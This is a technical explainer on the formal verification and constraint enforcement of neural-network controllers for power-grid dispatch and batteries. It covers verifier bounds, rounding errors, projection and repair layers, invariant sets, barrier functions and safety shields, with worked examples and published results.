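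The voltage bound of 0.35 pu on 793 buses is far from acceptable. Operators of high-voltage grids typically keep voltages within 5% to 10% of nominal. If the allowed band runs from 0.95 to 1.05 pu, a violation of 0.35 pu means a voltage of 0.60 or 1.40 pu. The operator can't fix this by tightening the limits in advance, because the margin would have to be 0.35 pu on each side and the whole band is only 0.10 pu wide. Giraud and colleagues say that the bound might need to come down further before widespread use.

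The bound of 0.35 pu is an upper limit, so the worst violation may be smaller. The tests found a violation of 0.05 pu, which puts the true worst case between 0.05 and 0.35 pu. Without the penalty, the tests found a violation of 0.01 pu and the bound was 53.0 pu, which is unrealistic for a grid's voltage and mostly reflects how loose the bounds had become. The figures show that the penalty made the network much easier to bound, but because the two ranges overlap, they don't prove that it reduced the true worst case.

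Tests on smaller input domains also suggest that the bounds are loose. For the power networks, nearly all the proved bounds on violations fell close to zero as the range of demand narrowed, and at most 5% of the original bound remained. For the voltage networks, the bounds remained large even on very small domains. Giraud and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear formulas and the limited computing time.

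For generators, however, tests on the 118-bus grid found a real violation of 1.48 pu. Giraud and colleagues consider generator violations less serious because an operator can hold a generator at its limit. But the missing or surplus power must then be balanced elsewhere, which changes the line flows that the proof covered.

The best result is for the lines of the 57-bus grid, where the bound fell from 10.96 to zero, which proves that the calculated currents stay within their limits for every demand pattern in the domain. On the larger grids, the line bounds were still 0.61, 0.71 and 2.12. These figures are hard to translate into overloads because the paper gives no unit and its violation formula compares squared currents.

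The zero holds only for the currents that follow from the voltages the network outputs, and those voltages don't match the actual demand exactly. If the operator sends the generator settings to the real grid, consumers will draw what they need and the currents will differ from those in the proof. On the 57-bus grid, the average mismatch at individual loads was 1.6% for active power and 3.5% for reactive power, the part of AC power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. On the 793-bus grid, the penalty raised the average mismatch from about 10% to 15% for active power and from 18% to 28% for reactive power. These are averages from tests, and no proof bounds the mismatch.

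The power networks avoid this mismatch, and their bounds on generator voltage are smaller, at 0.10 pu or less with the penalty. On the 118-bus grid, the bound is zero. However, the 300-bus power network overloaded a line by 1.77 pu in the tests, and the verifier can't bound its line flows. An operator therefore has to choose between proofs about the lines and an exact power balance.

### What the verifier competition measures

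Results from the 2026 competition suggest that verifiers can handle AC dispatch much better than this. One benchmark had 69 problems about nine AC dispatch networks, with a limit of ten minutes per problem. α,β-CROWN solved 68, with 62 proofs and six counterexamples. Vibecheck solved 66, the next two tools solved 48 and 40, and no other tool solved more than 19.

But these questions cover much smaller regions. Each starts from a demand pattern with a known good plan and varies the demand around it. According to Ladner and colleagues, the problems' designers also adjusted the amount of variation and the tolerated violation until a simple search could no longer easily find a counterexample. A high score shows that verifiers can handle the AC equations close to a known operating point. Giraud and colleagues asked about every combination of loads between 60% and 100%, and they did not choose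 a tolerance to suit the network.

The effect of size is easier to see in the image classifiers that the competition used for another set of problems. Given 1,000 seconds per question, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 questions. Widening the network raised the share of timeouts from 6.6% to 14.3% in one case and from 2.4% to 4.0% in another, but made no difference in a third. The share of timeouts also depends on how the network was trained.

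The scores don't show that the tools' proofs are correct either. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox, which samples inputs and then searches near the most extreme outputs, earned credit for 204 "proofs" on the main set of problems, though its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer and NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, gave 94. Vibecheck gave none and came second overall, although its two developers had Claude Code, an AI coding agent, write it over two months. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require every tool to produce a written proof with its answer. For a power grid, such a proof would matter more than a slightly higher score, because someone else could check it.

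### Rounding

Most proofs ignore rounding, which can make the result of a calculation depend on the order of its steps. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Adding 1 twice therefore leaves the number unchanged, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. A graphics processor may sum the same numbers in a different order than the verifier does, and the order may also change between runs.

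Rounding errors can invalidate a proof. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used them to construct inputs that showed two verifiers to be unsound. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) proves that interval arithmetic covers the rounded result if the verifier and the deployed network perform the same operations in the same order. It also gives simple examples in which the intervals miss the result because the order differs. *TAO* (2025) notes that deployed software can change the order by merging steps or scheduling them differently.

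A verifier can allow for rounding, but this requires more computation. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes a mode that rounds every operation in the most pessimistic direction. The mode runs only on CPUs, and users can switch it off for speed. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) describes a method that covers all rounding modes and orders of operations on a GPU, but needs twice the memory and more than twice the arithmetic. Modelling the rounded arithmetic bit by bit is even harder in theory. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) reports that, for networks with coarsely rounded numbers, the problem is PSPACE-hard when the requirement is also stated in terms of bits. Most computer scientists believe such problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

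The competition changed its rules on rounding in 2026. Earlier editions allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so one tool could prove a property, another could disprove it, and both results could count as correct. Now a counterexample overturns a proof only if it breaks the requirement with no tolerance. If it comes within 0.0001 of breaking the requirement, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the proof stands.

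Calculations for AC grids can amplify rounding errors. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding can shift a voltage near 1 pu by about 0.00000006 pu. On the line with a reactance of 0.0002 pu, this becomes a current error of about 0.0003 pu. An engineer can allow for this by proving that the current stays below the limit by a margin, such as 0.001 pu, that exceeds the total rounding error across the whole calculation.

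## Can the limits be built into the network?

Verification shows how far a trained network can exceed a limit, but it doesn't stop the network from doing so. A designer can instead add a final step that turns any raw output into an allowed decision. If the network trains with this step in place, the limits hold whatever weights training produces.

### Budgets and ranges

For a fixed budget, the usual final step is softmax. If the network's raw outputs are $u_1, \dots, u_n$, recipient $i$ receives the share

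$$s_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}.$$

Softmax makes every share positive and makes the shares add up to one. The calculation takes almost no time, and the network can still approximate any division of the budget that varies continuously with the input, though no share can be exactly zero. But softmax can't enforce other limits. In the two-generator example at a demand of 100 MW, raw outputs of 1 and 0 give the cheap generator 73 MW and the expensive one 27 MW. Supply equals demand, but the line is overloaded by 13 MW.

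Clamping replaces a value outside a range with the nearest end of the range. If $u$ is the raw output for the cheap generator, the designer can set

$$p_1 = \min(\max(u, 0),\, 60,\, d), \qquad p_2 = d - p_1.$$

At a demand of 120 MW, the slightly wrong network from the section on verification sent 60.83 MW down the line. With the clamp, it sends 60 MW. The guarantee is exact and covers every demand. The clamp also leaves allowed values unchanged, so the network can still approximate any allowed rule.

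This works only because the designer knows that the line can carry 60 MW and that the flow on it equals $p_1$. If hot weather lowers the line's capacity to 55 MW, the clamped controller can overload it by 5 MW. If someone connects a 10 MW solar farm next to the cheap generator, the flow can reach 70 MW while $p_1$ stays within its range. On a larger grid, the designer needs the grid's equations to work out the flow on each line.

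A built-in limit needs a model of the system. The network's weights can still be learned from reward alone, but the final step uses equations for the system, so the controller as a whole is no longer purely model-free. Its guarantee also depends on how accurate those equations are. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn in *CAffNet* that such a guarantee doesn't show that the list of limits is complete or that the model is accurate.

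### The nearest allowed decision

In the DC model, the limits for a given input $x$ are linear and have the form $A(x)\,y \le b(x)$, where $y$ is the decision. An equation such as the power balance counts as two inequalities. Orthogonal projection replaces the raw output $u$ with the closest decision that meets all of them:

$$\min_y \; \|y - u\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad A(x)\,y \le b(x).$$

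Suppose demand is 100 MW and the network assigns 70 MW to the cheap generator and 20 MW to the expensive one. The closest plan that meets demand is 75 and 25 MW, but it overloads the line. The closest plan that also stays within the line limit is 60 and 40 MW.

Projection works for any convex set of decisions, meaning one in which any blend of two allowed decisions is also allowed. It never moves an output further from any allowed decision, so if the raw network is within 1 MW of the best allowed rule, the projected network is too. Projection therefore doesn't reduce the network's ability to approximate allowed rules.

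The drawback is that, with many linear limits, each decision requires solving a quadratic program. The usual solvers are iterative, so the limits hold only to within the solver's tolerance. Chehade and Zhu (2026) point out in *Loop-OPF* that projecting a dispatch plan onto the grid's limits is about as hard as solving the dispatch problem itself. An operator who has to solve such a hard projection for every decision gains little from using the network.

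### Scaling back towards a safe point

A radial map, also called a gauge map, avoids the quadratic program. The designer picks an anchor $u_0$ strictly inside the limits. If the raw output breaks a limit, the map moves it straight towards the anchor until every limit holds. For linear limits with rows $a_i$ and right-hand sides $b_i$, the fraction of the distance to keep is

$$\alpha = \min\left\{1,\; \min_{i:\; a_i^T(u-u_0) > 0} \frac{b_i - a_i^T u_0}{a_i^T (u - u_0)}\right\}.$$

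With an anchor of 30 MW for the cheap generator and a raw output of 70 MW, the line limit gives a scaling factor of (60 − 30)/(70 − 30) = 0.75, so the decision is 30 + 0.75 × 40 = 60 MW. This calculation is exact and takes one division per limit. For curved convex limits, a search between the anchor and the raw output finds the boundary. RAYEN, a radial layer from 2023, handles linear and quadratic limits and some limits on matrices. It also leaves allowed outputs unchanged, so the network can still approximate any allowed rule.

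In the example, an anchor of 30 MW is inside the limits for every demand from 40 to 120 MW. A large grid may need a new anchor for each demand pattern. Finding one each time adds computation, as Schneider and Kuhn (2026) acknowledge in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*.

### Completing a plan from the equations

AC dispatch has nonlinear equations, and its allowed decisions don't form a convex set. DC3, short for "deep constraint completion and correction", is a 2021 method for such problems. The network predicts only some of the variables, and a solver calculates the rest from the equations. A series of small corrections then reduces any violations of the inequalities.

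In the two-generator example, the network predicts $p_1$ = 70 MW and completion gives $p_2$ = 30 MW. The line is overloaded by 10 MW. Each correction lowers $p_1$ a little and raises $p_2$ by the same amount, so supply always equals demand. If every correction removes a fifth of the overload, 1.1 MW remains after ten corrections and about 0.0001 MW after fifty. The overload never reaches zero, so Zhao and colleagues classify DC3's guarantee as asymptotic. They also list as unknown whether a DC3 network can approximate any allowed function.

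On harder problems, the corrections may not converge. *Only Project Once* (Aebersold, Massoudi and Fuge, 2026) compared several repair methods on AC dispatch for a 57-bus grid with 576 constraints. With DC3, the largest violation averaged 0.0053 over ten training runs. FSNet, which replaces completion with gradient steps on all the constraints, is proven to converge under certain conditions, but here its violations exceeded $10^{15}$. Two other iterative methods, SnareNet and ENFORCE, didn't converge. An operator who uses such a method has to check each decision before sending it to the equipment, because the repair may have left some constraints violated.

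### Closed formulas for linear limits

For a single linear limit $a^T y \le b$, projection needs no solver, because a formula gives the answer:

$$y = u - \frac{a}{\|a\|^2}\,\max(0,\; a^T u - b).$$

HardNet (Min and Azizan, 2024) extends this idea to several limits that change with the input. It enforces them exactly, and the network can still approximate any function that satisfies them. But the limits must be linearly independent, so there can be no more two-sided limits than outputs.

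Even the two-generator grid breaks this condition if the network outputs both $p_1$ and $p_2$, because there are three limits: a range for $p_1$, a range for $p_2$ and the power balance. A designer can avoid this by leaving $p_2$ out of the output and combining the remaining limits into one range for $p_1$. That won't be enough on a large grid. One test grid with 1,354 buses has 260 generators and 1,991 lines, each with a limit in both directions.

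CAffNet removes the restriction by trying combinations of limits. For each combination $\gamma$ of at most as many limits as there are outputs, it treats those limits as equations and calculates the candidate

$$y_\gamma = u - A_\gamma^{\dagger}(A_\gamma u - b_\gamma) + (I - A_\gamma^{\dagger} A_\gamma)\,w.$$

Here $A_\gamma^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse that exists for every matrix. The first part moves $u$ onto the chosen limits. The last part slides the result along them by an amount $w$ that a second network learns. CAffNet then discards every candidate that breaks another limit and keeps the remaining one closest to $u$. If $u$ is already allowed, CAffNet leaves it unchanged.

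If the raw plan is again 70 and 20 MW, with $w = 0$, enforcing only the power balance gives 75 and 25 MW, which overloads the line. Enforcing only the line limit gives 60 and 20 MW, which doesn't meet demand. Enforcing both gives 60 and 40 MW, which is allowed. Setting $p_1$ to zero and meeting demand from the expensive generator is also allowed, but it is further from the raw plan, so CAffNet selects 60 and 40 MW.

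Zhao and colleagues prove that CAffNet's output always meets the limits if any allowed decision exists, and that the network can still approximate any continuous function that meets them. In one test with five outputs, five inequalities and three equations, CAffNet broke no limits, while HardNet broke nearly all the equations, by up to 0.014 on average. CAffNet took 1.3 seconds for 1,000 problems, against 26 seconds for Ipopt, a standard nonlinear solver, and 0.002 seconds for HardNet. In a simulation of a robot steering around obstacles, CAffNet again broke no limits, but its objective value (lower is better) was nearly twice that of the HardNet controller, which hit obstacles.

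The number of combinations is the main obstacle to larger problems. The test with five outputs had 1,023 combinations. A 300-bus grid with 69 generators and 411 lines has more than $10^{100}$ ways to choose 69 line limits. A lighter version of CAffNet skips combinations of intermediate size, which nearly halved the running time in the small test, but on this grid it would still have to try every combination of 69 line limits.

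CAffNet's decision can also jump when two candidates are equally close to the raw output, which can make a controller switch rapidly back and forth. In *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations*, Mestres, Cortés and Sontag (2025) construct a smooth controller that meets any number of linear limits. It minimises a function that grows without bound near each limit, so the minimum always lies strictly inside the limits. To save time, they train a network to imitate this controller, but the network lacks the original's guarantee. Adding a layer such as HardNet restores the guarantee, but the controller may then no longer be smooth.

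### Separate regions of allowed decisions

Many power stations can't run at very low output. Suppose the expensive generator must either be off or produce at least 20 MW. At a demand of 50 MW, it can produce nothing or 20 MW, but not the average, 10 MW. The allowed plans form two separate pieces, so methods that require a convex set don't apply.

*ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) handles limits of this kind when each piece has flat sides. A classifier trained in advance estimates the distance from the raw output to each piece. The method rules out empty pieces, and a quadratic program projects the output onto the piece estimated to be closest. If the network proposes 8 MW from the expensive generator, the closest allowed plan switches it off. If the classifier wrongly picks the other piece, the generator produces 20 MW, which costs more but is still allowed. The guarantee therefore doesn't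 depend on the classifier's accuracy. In tests on a simple moving mass, ShardNet controllers stayed safe in every run that started in a verified region.

Some limits are too complicated to write as a union of flat-sided pieces. *Improving Feasibility via Fast Autoencoder-Based Projections* (Chzhen and Donti, 2026) describes a way to learn them from examples of allowed and forbidden decisions. One network, the encoder, is trained to map allowed decisions to points inside a ball in a new space, and forbidden ones to points outside it. A second network, the decoder, maps points back to decisions. To repair a raw output, the method encodes it, moves it into the ball and decodes it. In tests on optimisation problems, this took a fraction of a millisecond and gave an allowed decision close to 100% of the time. But the encoder and decoder are ordinary trained networks, so there is no proof that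 every point in the ball decodes to an allowed decision. Chzhen and Donti recommend exact methods where safety depends on the limits.

### Solvers inside AC dispatch networks

For AC grids, designers can put a conventional solver inside the network. *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF* (Chen, Knueven and Jones, 2026) starts from a DC plan. A network predicts how far each generator's output should move from that plan and what the generator voltages should be. The solver, Ipopt, then looks for a plan that meets every AC limit, has a low cost and is close to the network's prediction. Training reduces the distance between the prediction and Ipopt's plan, so the network learns to propose plans that need little repair.

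The tests used grids with 118 and 9,241 buses, with loads between 80% and 120% of nominal. Every plan for the 100 test patterns on each grid met all the limits. On the larger grid, the plans cost 0.07% more than those Ipopt found on its own. A decision took 5 seconds instead of 8, so the method lost nearly all of a plain network's speed advantage. Ipopt also isn't guaranteed to succeed, because a solver for a non-convex problem can fail to find an allowed plan even if one exists.

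A faster version replaces Ipopt with a power-flow solver, which makes supply match demand but doesn't enforce the other limits. It ran in 0.2 seconds, 40 times as fast as Ipopt alone. But the largest violation in each test case averaged 0.66 pu, which would be 66 megavolt-amperes of reactive power on the study's reference scale. The average violation given in the abstract is only about 0.0001 because it covers some 28,000 quantities, most of which are within their limits.

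DC3 worked well on the 118-bus grid, with a largest violation of 0.0008. Its training failed on the 9,241-bus grid because a newly initialised network proposes nearly random generator settings, and the power-flow solver found no solution for them, which left the network nothing to learn from. DC3 could learn after the network was first trained on solved AC cases, but its largest violation averaged 4.43.

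*Unsupervised Learning for AC Optimal Power Flow with Fast Physics-Aware Layer* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) embeds a faster power-flow solver, whose work per iteration grows with the square of the number of buses instead of the cube. This solver too guarantees only the power balance, and only once it has converged. Training penalizes violations of the remaining limits.

### A solver unrolled into layers

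Loop-OPF turns the steps of a solver into the network's layers. It solves the DC problem with the primal-dual hybrid gradient method, which needs only simple arithmetic at each step. For the two-generator example, one layer computes

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \sigma(p_1 + p_2 - d), \qquad \nu \leftarrow \max(0,\; \nu + \sigma(p_1 - 60)),$$

$$p_1 \leftarrow \max(0,\; p_1 - \tau(20 + \lambda + \nu)), \qquad p_2 \leftarrow \max(0,\; p_2 - \tau(50 + \lambda)).$$

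The multiplier $\nu$ acts as a charge for using the line and rises while the line is overloaded. The multiplier $\lambda$ falls while supply is short, which raises both generators' output. At a demand of 100 MW, the four numbers stop changing only at $p_1 = 60$, $p_2 = 40$, $\lambda = -50$ and $\nu = 30$, and these values of $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the cheapest allowed plan.

The network is closer to a tuned solver than to an ordinary neural network, because training adjusts only the step sizes $\sigma$ and $\tau$. In the tests, two learned numbers per grid determined all of them. The step sizes affect how quickly the layers converge but not the plan they converge to, so Chehade and Zhu can prove that the final plan is optimal and meets every limit, regardless of training.

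The proof holds only at convergence. On the 1,354-bus grid, the worst overload in each test case averaged 4.09 MW after 2,400 steps and 0.004 MW after 10,000. Each step took 1.5 to 2 milliseconds, so 10,000 steps take 15 to 20 seconds. On the 9,241-bus grid, the worst overload averaged 0.32% of the line's capacity, compared with 0.94% for the best of five other learning methods. This comparison may favor Loop-OPF, because the other methods kept training settings chosen for a 300-bus grid. On three of the four grids, training roughly halved the number of steps needed. The fourth had hardly any congested lines, and training made no visible difference.

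Loop-OPF can also include limits for possible line failures. On a 300-bus grid with 32 such failures, it met every limit to within 0.001 MW in all test cases, while the two comparison networks did so in 1.4% and 15.7% of cases.

### Side effects on training

A final step that moves forbidden outputs onto a limit can prevent training from correcting errors. Suppose the best plan sends 40 MW down a line with a 60 MW limit, but the network's raw output is 70 MW. The clamp reduces this to 60 MW. If the raw output drops to 69 MW, the decision is still 60 MW and the cost doesn't change, so gradient descent doesn't lower the output any further. With many outputs, orthogonal projection and radial maps remove the gradient in only some directions, but training can still slow down or stall.

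Schneider and Kuhn's remedy, soft-radial projection, maps every raw output to a point strictly inside the limits, and no two outputs to the same point. If $q(u)$ is the result of the ordinary radial map, their layer returns

$$u_0 + r\big(\|u - u_0\|^2\big)\,\big(q(u) - u_0\big),$$

where $r$ rises towards 1 but never reaches it. With $r(\rho) = 0.1 + 0.9\,\rho/(\rho + 100)$ and an anchor of 30 MW, a raw output of 70 MW becomes 58.41 MW and one of 69 MW becomes 58.33 MW. The difference is small, but it tells training which way to go.

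However, the decision never quite reaches the limit, where the cheapest dispatch plan usually lies. Sending 58.41 instead of 60 MW costs 48 an hour. Schneider and Kuhn prove that the network can still approximate any allowed continuous function. It can get arbitrarily close to the limit, but this requires a very large raw output, which makes the training signal fade again. The layer also changes outputs that were already allowed (50 MW becomes 46.4 MW), so it is unsuitable for a network trained without it.

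They tested the layers on a simulated ride-sharing service that divides its vehicles among 150 zones, with at most 10% of the fleet in any one zone:

| Final step | Demand served | Computing time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, without the 10% cap | 84% | 0.34 |
| Orthogonal projection | 72% | 10.65 |
| Radial map (RAYEN) | 84% | 0.79 |
| Soft-radial projection | 84% | 0.89 |
| DC3, adapted | 84% | 17.15 |
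| HardNet, adapted | 84% | 13.57 |

Only orthogonal projection did worse than the rest, which fits the idea that it loses part of the training signal. The soft version did no better than the ordinary radial map on this task. It did have an advantage on a second task, dividing money among 11 investments, where its average return relative to risk was 0.70, compared with 0.60 for RAYEN and 0.44 for orthogonal projection.

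Repair during training can also keep the network from learning to produce good plans itself, because if repair removes every violation, a penalty on the repaired decision is always zero. Aebersold and colleagues therefore apply a single repair step during training and penalise violations in the raw output. The penalty for violating a limit grows if the repair step leaves a violation above a chosen threshold, and shrinks otherwise. In use, the network's output gets up to ten repair steps. On the 57-bus grid, the largest violation was 0.0015, compared with 0.0053 for DC3, and training took under four hours instead of almost ten. Leaving repair out of training takes even less computation, but in their tests it often led to poor plans.

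Training through a solver also takes a lot of computation, because ordinary backpropagation has to store every step. Zhang, Yu and colleagues backpropagate through only the last few steps, and prove that the gradient still points in roughly the right direction if the solver has nearly converged. Loop-OPF calculates the gradient from the final plan alone, so its memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps.

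### When no decision is allowed

None of these guarantees applies if the limits contradict each other. Suppose a fault leaves the expensive generator with a maximum output of 50 MW. The two generators can then deliver at most 60 + 50 = 110 MW, so no plan can meet a demand of 120 MW within the limits. Orthogonal projection has no solution, and CAffNet discards all its candidates. In Loop-OPF, the multipliers keep growing and the plan never converges. Clamping still returns $p_1 = 60$ and $p_2 = 60$, but the expensive generator can't deliver 60 MW.

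If the limits are linear and demand appears only on their right-hand side, engineers can check in advance that every demand pattern in the input domain has a plan that meets the limits. They only need to find such a plan for each corner of the domain, because any other pattern is a weighted average of corner patterns, and the same weighted average of their plans meets its limits. With 15 consumers there are 32,768 corners, which is manageable, but with 99 there are about $6 \times 10^{29}$.

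Otherwise the designer has to decide which limit to relax. One option is to let the controller disconnect some consumers, with a very high penalty for doing so. If $s$ is the demand left unserved, the power balance becomes $p_1 + p_2 + s = d$, and an allowed plan always exists. In the example, the best plan disconnects 10 MW and keeps the line within its limit. For AC grids, Zhang, Yu and colleagues describe an earlier network, QCQP-Net, that relaxes the power-flow equations when they may have no exact solution and minimizes the mismatch. That lets training continue, but the resulting plan doesn't satisfy the original equations.

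In a feedback loop, the controller can cause this situation itself, as in the earlier example where the expensive generator can add only 10 MW per step. Every layer described here would have let the controller take all 60 MW from the cheap generator before demand jumped, unless the designer had added a limit that keeps the expensive generator's output high enough.

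## How can a controller be kept safe over time?

A battery holds 20 MWh. Its controller may buy or sell up to 10 MWh an hour, as long as the charge stays between zero and 40 MWh. Prices are high, so the controller sells 10 MWh, which breaks no limit. In the next hour a power station fails and the battery has to cover a shortage of 15 MWh, but it has only 10 MWh left, so no decision the controller makes then can cover the shortage. A clamp, a projection layer or a proof over the whole input domain would have allowed the sale, because each applies to one decision at a time.

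The controller should have kept 15 MWh in reserve, but that figure depends on which shortages can occur. Suppose a shortage lasts one hour, never exceeds 15 MWh and comes without warning. The battery can't recharge during a shortage, but at least two normal hours always follow. Under these assumptions, the battery needs at least 15 MWh whenever a shortage could start in the next hour. It can be empty right after a shortage, because two hours of buying bring it back to 20 MWh. After the first of those two hours, it needs at least 5 MWh.

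### Invariant sets

These states form an invariant set, because some allowed decision always keeps the battery among them. In symbols, a set $\Omega$ of states within the limits is invariant if

$$\text{for every } x \in \Omega \text{ there is an allowed } u \text{ with } f(x,u,w) \in \Omega \text{ for every } w \in \mathcal{W},$$

where $f$ gives the next state and $\mathcal{W}$ contains all the disturbances that the engineers allow for. The state $x$ here includes the time since the last shortage as well as the charge. The condition covers a single step, but if it holds for every state in the set, it can be applied again at the next step and so covers all future time.

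To find the largest invariant set, an analyst can start with all states within the limits and delete those from which a disturbance could force the system out. From some of the remaining states, a disturbance may still force the system into a deleted one, so the analyst repeats the deletion until nothing changes. Suppose only one normal hour follows each shortage. The battery loses 15 MWh in each shortage and regains at most 10 before the next, so it needs 15 MWh to survive one shortage, 20 to survive two and 40 to survive six. Surviving seven would take 45 MWh, more than it can hold, so the deletion leaves no states. No controller can keep this battery safe forever, and a larger battery would only fail later, which is useful to know before training a controller.

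The deletion is easy for one battery. With 30 state variables and ten levels for each, it would have to work through $10^{30}$ states.

### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A barrier function $h$, like the one fitted to sampled transitions in the section on testing, is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it. A controller satisfies the barrier condition if, at every step that starts inside the set,

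$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(x_k), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

A controller that does so never leaves the set. For the battery, $h$ can be the charge minus the reserve required at the time. If the battery holds 20 MWh in a normal hour, when the reserve is 15 MWh, then $h = 5$. With $\alpha = 1$, the controller may sell all 5 MWh this hour and reach the reserve immediately. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it may sell only 2.5 MWh this hour and 1.25 MWh in the next, so it approaches the reserve more slowly.

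To prove that a particular controller is safe, an analyst has to show that its own decisions meet this condition. A control barrier function requires only that every safe state has at least one allowed decision that meets the condition, so something else must ensure that the controller picks such a decision.

A Lyapunov function $V$ measures how far the system is from a target state. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and must shrink at every step:

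$$V(x_{k+1}) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x_k), \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1.$$

This proves that the system returns to the target after being pushed away from it. It also gives an invariant set, because once the system is in a state with $V$ below some level $\rho$, it stays below that level. If all the states below that level are within the limits, the system also stays within the limits.

Under constant disturbances, the system never quite settles. Li and colleagues, in their tutorial on the verifier α,β-CROWN, give a condition for keeping it within bounds. If a disturbance can add at most $v$ to $V$ in each step, the system stays below the level $\rho$ as long as $v/\kappa \le \rho$. Suppose that each hour a controller closes half the gap to a target of 25 MWh, and forecast errors shift the charge by up to 4 MWh. If $V$ is the gap, then $\kappa$ is 0.5, $v$ is 4 and $v/\kappa$ is 8. A charge that starts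 between 17 and 33 MWh therefore stays in that range, except during shortages.

### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis bounds the states a system can reach. It starts with a set of initial states, computes a set containing every state that can follow one step later, and repeats the calculation from that new set. If none of the computed sets contains a forbidden state, the system is safe for that many steps, but the result doesn't cover later steps.

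Bound propagation can carry out each step by putting a box around all possible next states. The box is correct but usually includes states that the system can't reach, and the next step has to start from those too. Take two quantities that change according to

$$a' = 0.7\,(a + b), \qquad b' = 0.7\,(a - b).$$

The distance from zero, $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, shrinks by 1% per step, so if $a$ and $b$ both start between −1 and 1, neither can ever exceed 1.42 in size. But the tightest box around the next states runs from −1.4 to 1.4 in both $a$ and $b$, and each further step makes the box 1.4 times as wide. After 24 steps it runs from about −3,200 to 3,200.

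A verifier can avoid the boxes between steps by treating all 24 steps as one formula. That formula contains 24 copies of the controller, which makes it equivalent to a much deeper network, and bounds on deep networks also become loose. An invariant set avoids this problem because the proof needs to cover only one step, but someone has to find the set first.

### Proofs made before operation

Li and colleagues show how to check an invariant set with α,β-CROWN. They combine the controller, the equations of the physical system and the Lyapunov function into one formula. The verifier accepts only box-shaped regions, whereas the region where $V$ is below $\rho$ can have any shape. They therefore ask it to prove, for every state $x$ in a box $\mathcal{B}$, that

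$$V(x) \ge \rho \quad\text{or}\quad \big(V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)V(x) \;\text{ and }\; g(x) \in \mathcal{B}\big),$$

where $g(x)$ is the state that follows $x$ under the controller. States at or above the level $\rho$ pass automatically. All other states in the box form an invariant set, because the next state is again below $\rho$ and can't have jumped out of the box.

The tutorial's worked examples have one or two state variables, including the Van der Pol oscillator, a textbook system with two. If the bounds are loose, the verifier has to split the box of states into smaller pieces. Halving every side three times gives 64 pieces with two variables but about $10^{27}$ with 30. The verifier rarely needs all of these pieces, so the number of variables is not a strict limit, but a power grid is a much larger problem than these examples.

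How a controller is trained also affects how hard it is to verify. A common method searches for states that break the condition and adds them to the training data. Li and colleagues instead recommend including the verifier's own bound in the training score, as Giraud and colleagues did for AC dispatch. For a simulated drone that moves in two dimensions, this made verification five times as fast.

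A designer can also build the barrier condition into the controller. For many physical systems the condition is a linear limit on the decision, so a layer such as CAffNet can enforce it. *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this and uses a second network to learn how quickly the system may approach the boundary. The test system was a point with two state variables that had to steer around three obstacles. A conventional safety layer with a badly chosen fixed rate had an objective value of 1,095, where lower is better. A well-chosen fixed rate reduced this to 379, and the learned rate reduced it to 226 on average over five training runs. The paper's controllers never broke the barrier condition, while an ordinary network trained with penalties broke it in 2.7% of test cases.

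The largest system in the study was an aircraft with seven state variables and three controls, which had to stay out of forbidden airspace. The tests again produced no violations. However, the method takes a valid barrier function as given, and finding one takes much of the effort. In the obstacle test, the team assumed that the smoothed function describing each obstacle was valid. The built-in condition was also only slightly faster than a conventional layer, taking 11.3 seconds on the test set compared with about 13.6.

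Differential dynamic logic is a logic for proving statements about systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses it to prove that any controller is safe forever if it obeys a control envelope, a rule that lists the safe decisions in each state. A network verifier then only has to show that the network always obeys the envelope. For the battery, the envelope in a normal hour might be "sell at most the charge minus 15 MWh". An analyst can check that the network obeys this limit at all charges from 15 to 40 MWh without simulating the battery over time.

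Teuber and colleagues applied their method to eight networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. They took the networks and the proved envelope from earlier research. Six of the networks were unsafe. The remaining two were safe for all time if the other aircraft flew level, but could allow a collision if it was climbing or descending. For the unsafe cases, the method lists every region of states in which the network breaks the envelope, so the designers know what to fix. It can also handle envelopes that contain products of variables, which many network verifiers can't. The result covers only two aircraft and vertical manoeuvres. A similar proof for a power grid would first need a proved envelope for the grid.

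### Checking decisions during operation

A safety layer, or shield, predicts the effect of each decision the network proposes and lets the decision through if it predicts a safe result. Otherwise it substitutes a safe decision or hands over to a fallback controller simple enough to prove safe. The guarantee depends on the prediction, the test for safety and the fallback, so it doesn't require a proof about the network.

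In *Safe Receding Horizon Mixed-Integer Differentiable Predictive Control for Degradation-Aware Battery Dispatch*, Safarzadeh Ravajiri, Drgoňa and Hobbs (2026) designed a safety layer for a home battery with solar panels. Every hour, a network chooses whether to charge, discharge or do nothing, and how much power to use. If the charge would leave its limits, the layer changes the power to the nearest allowed value. They proved that the charge stays within its limits forever, whatever the network's weights. Zero power is always allowed and leaves the charge unchanged, so the set of all allowed charges is already invariant and the layer only needs to check one step ahead.

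In a seven-day test, the controller's costs were 6.9% higher than those of a conventional optimiser that solved a mixed-integer program every hour. The controller made each decision in 0.11 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for the optimiser.

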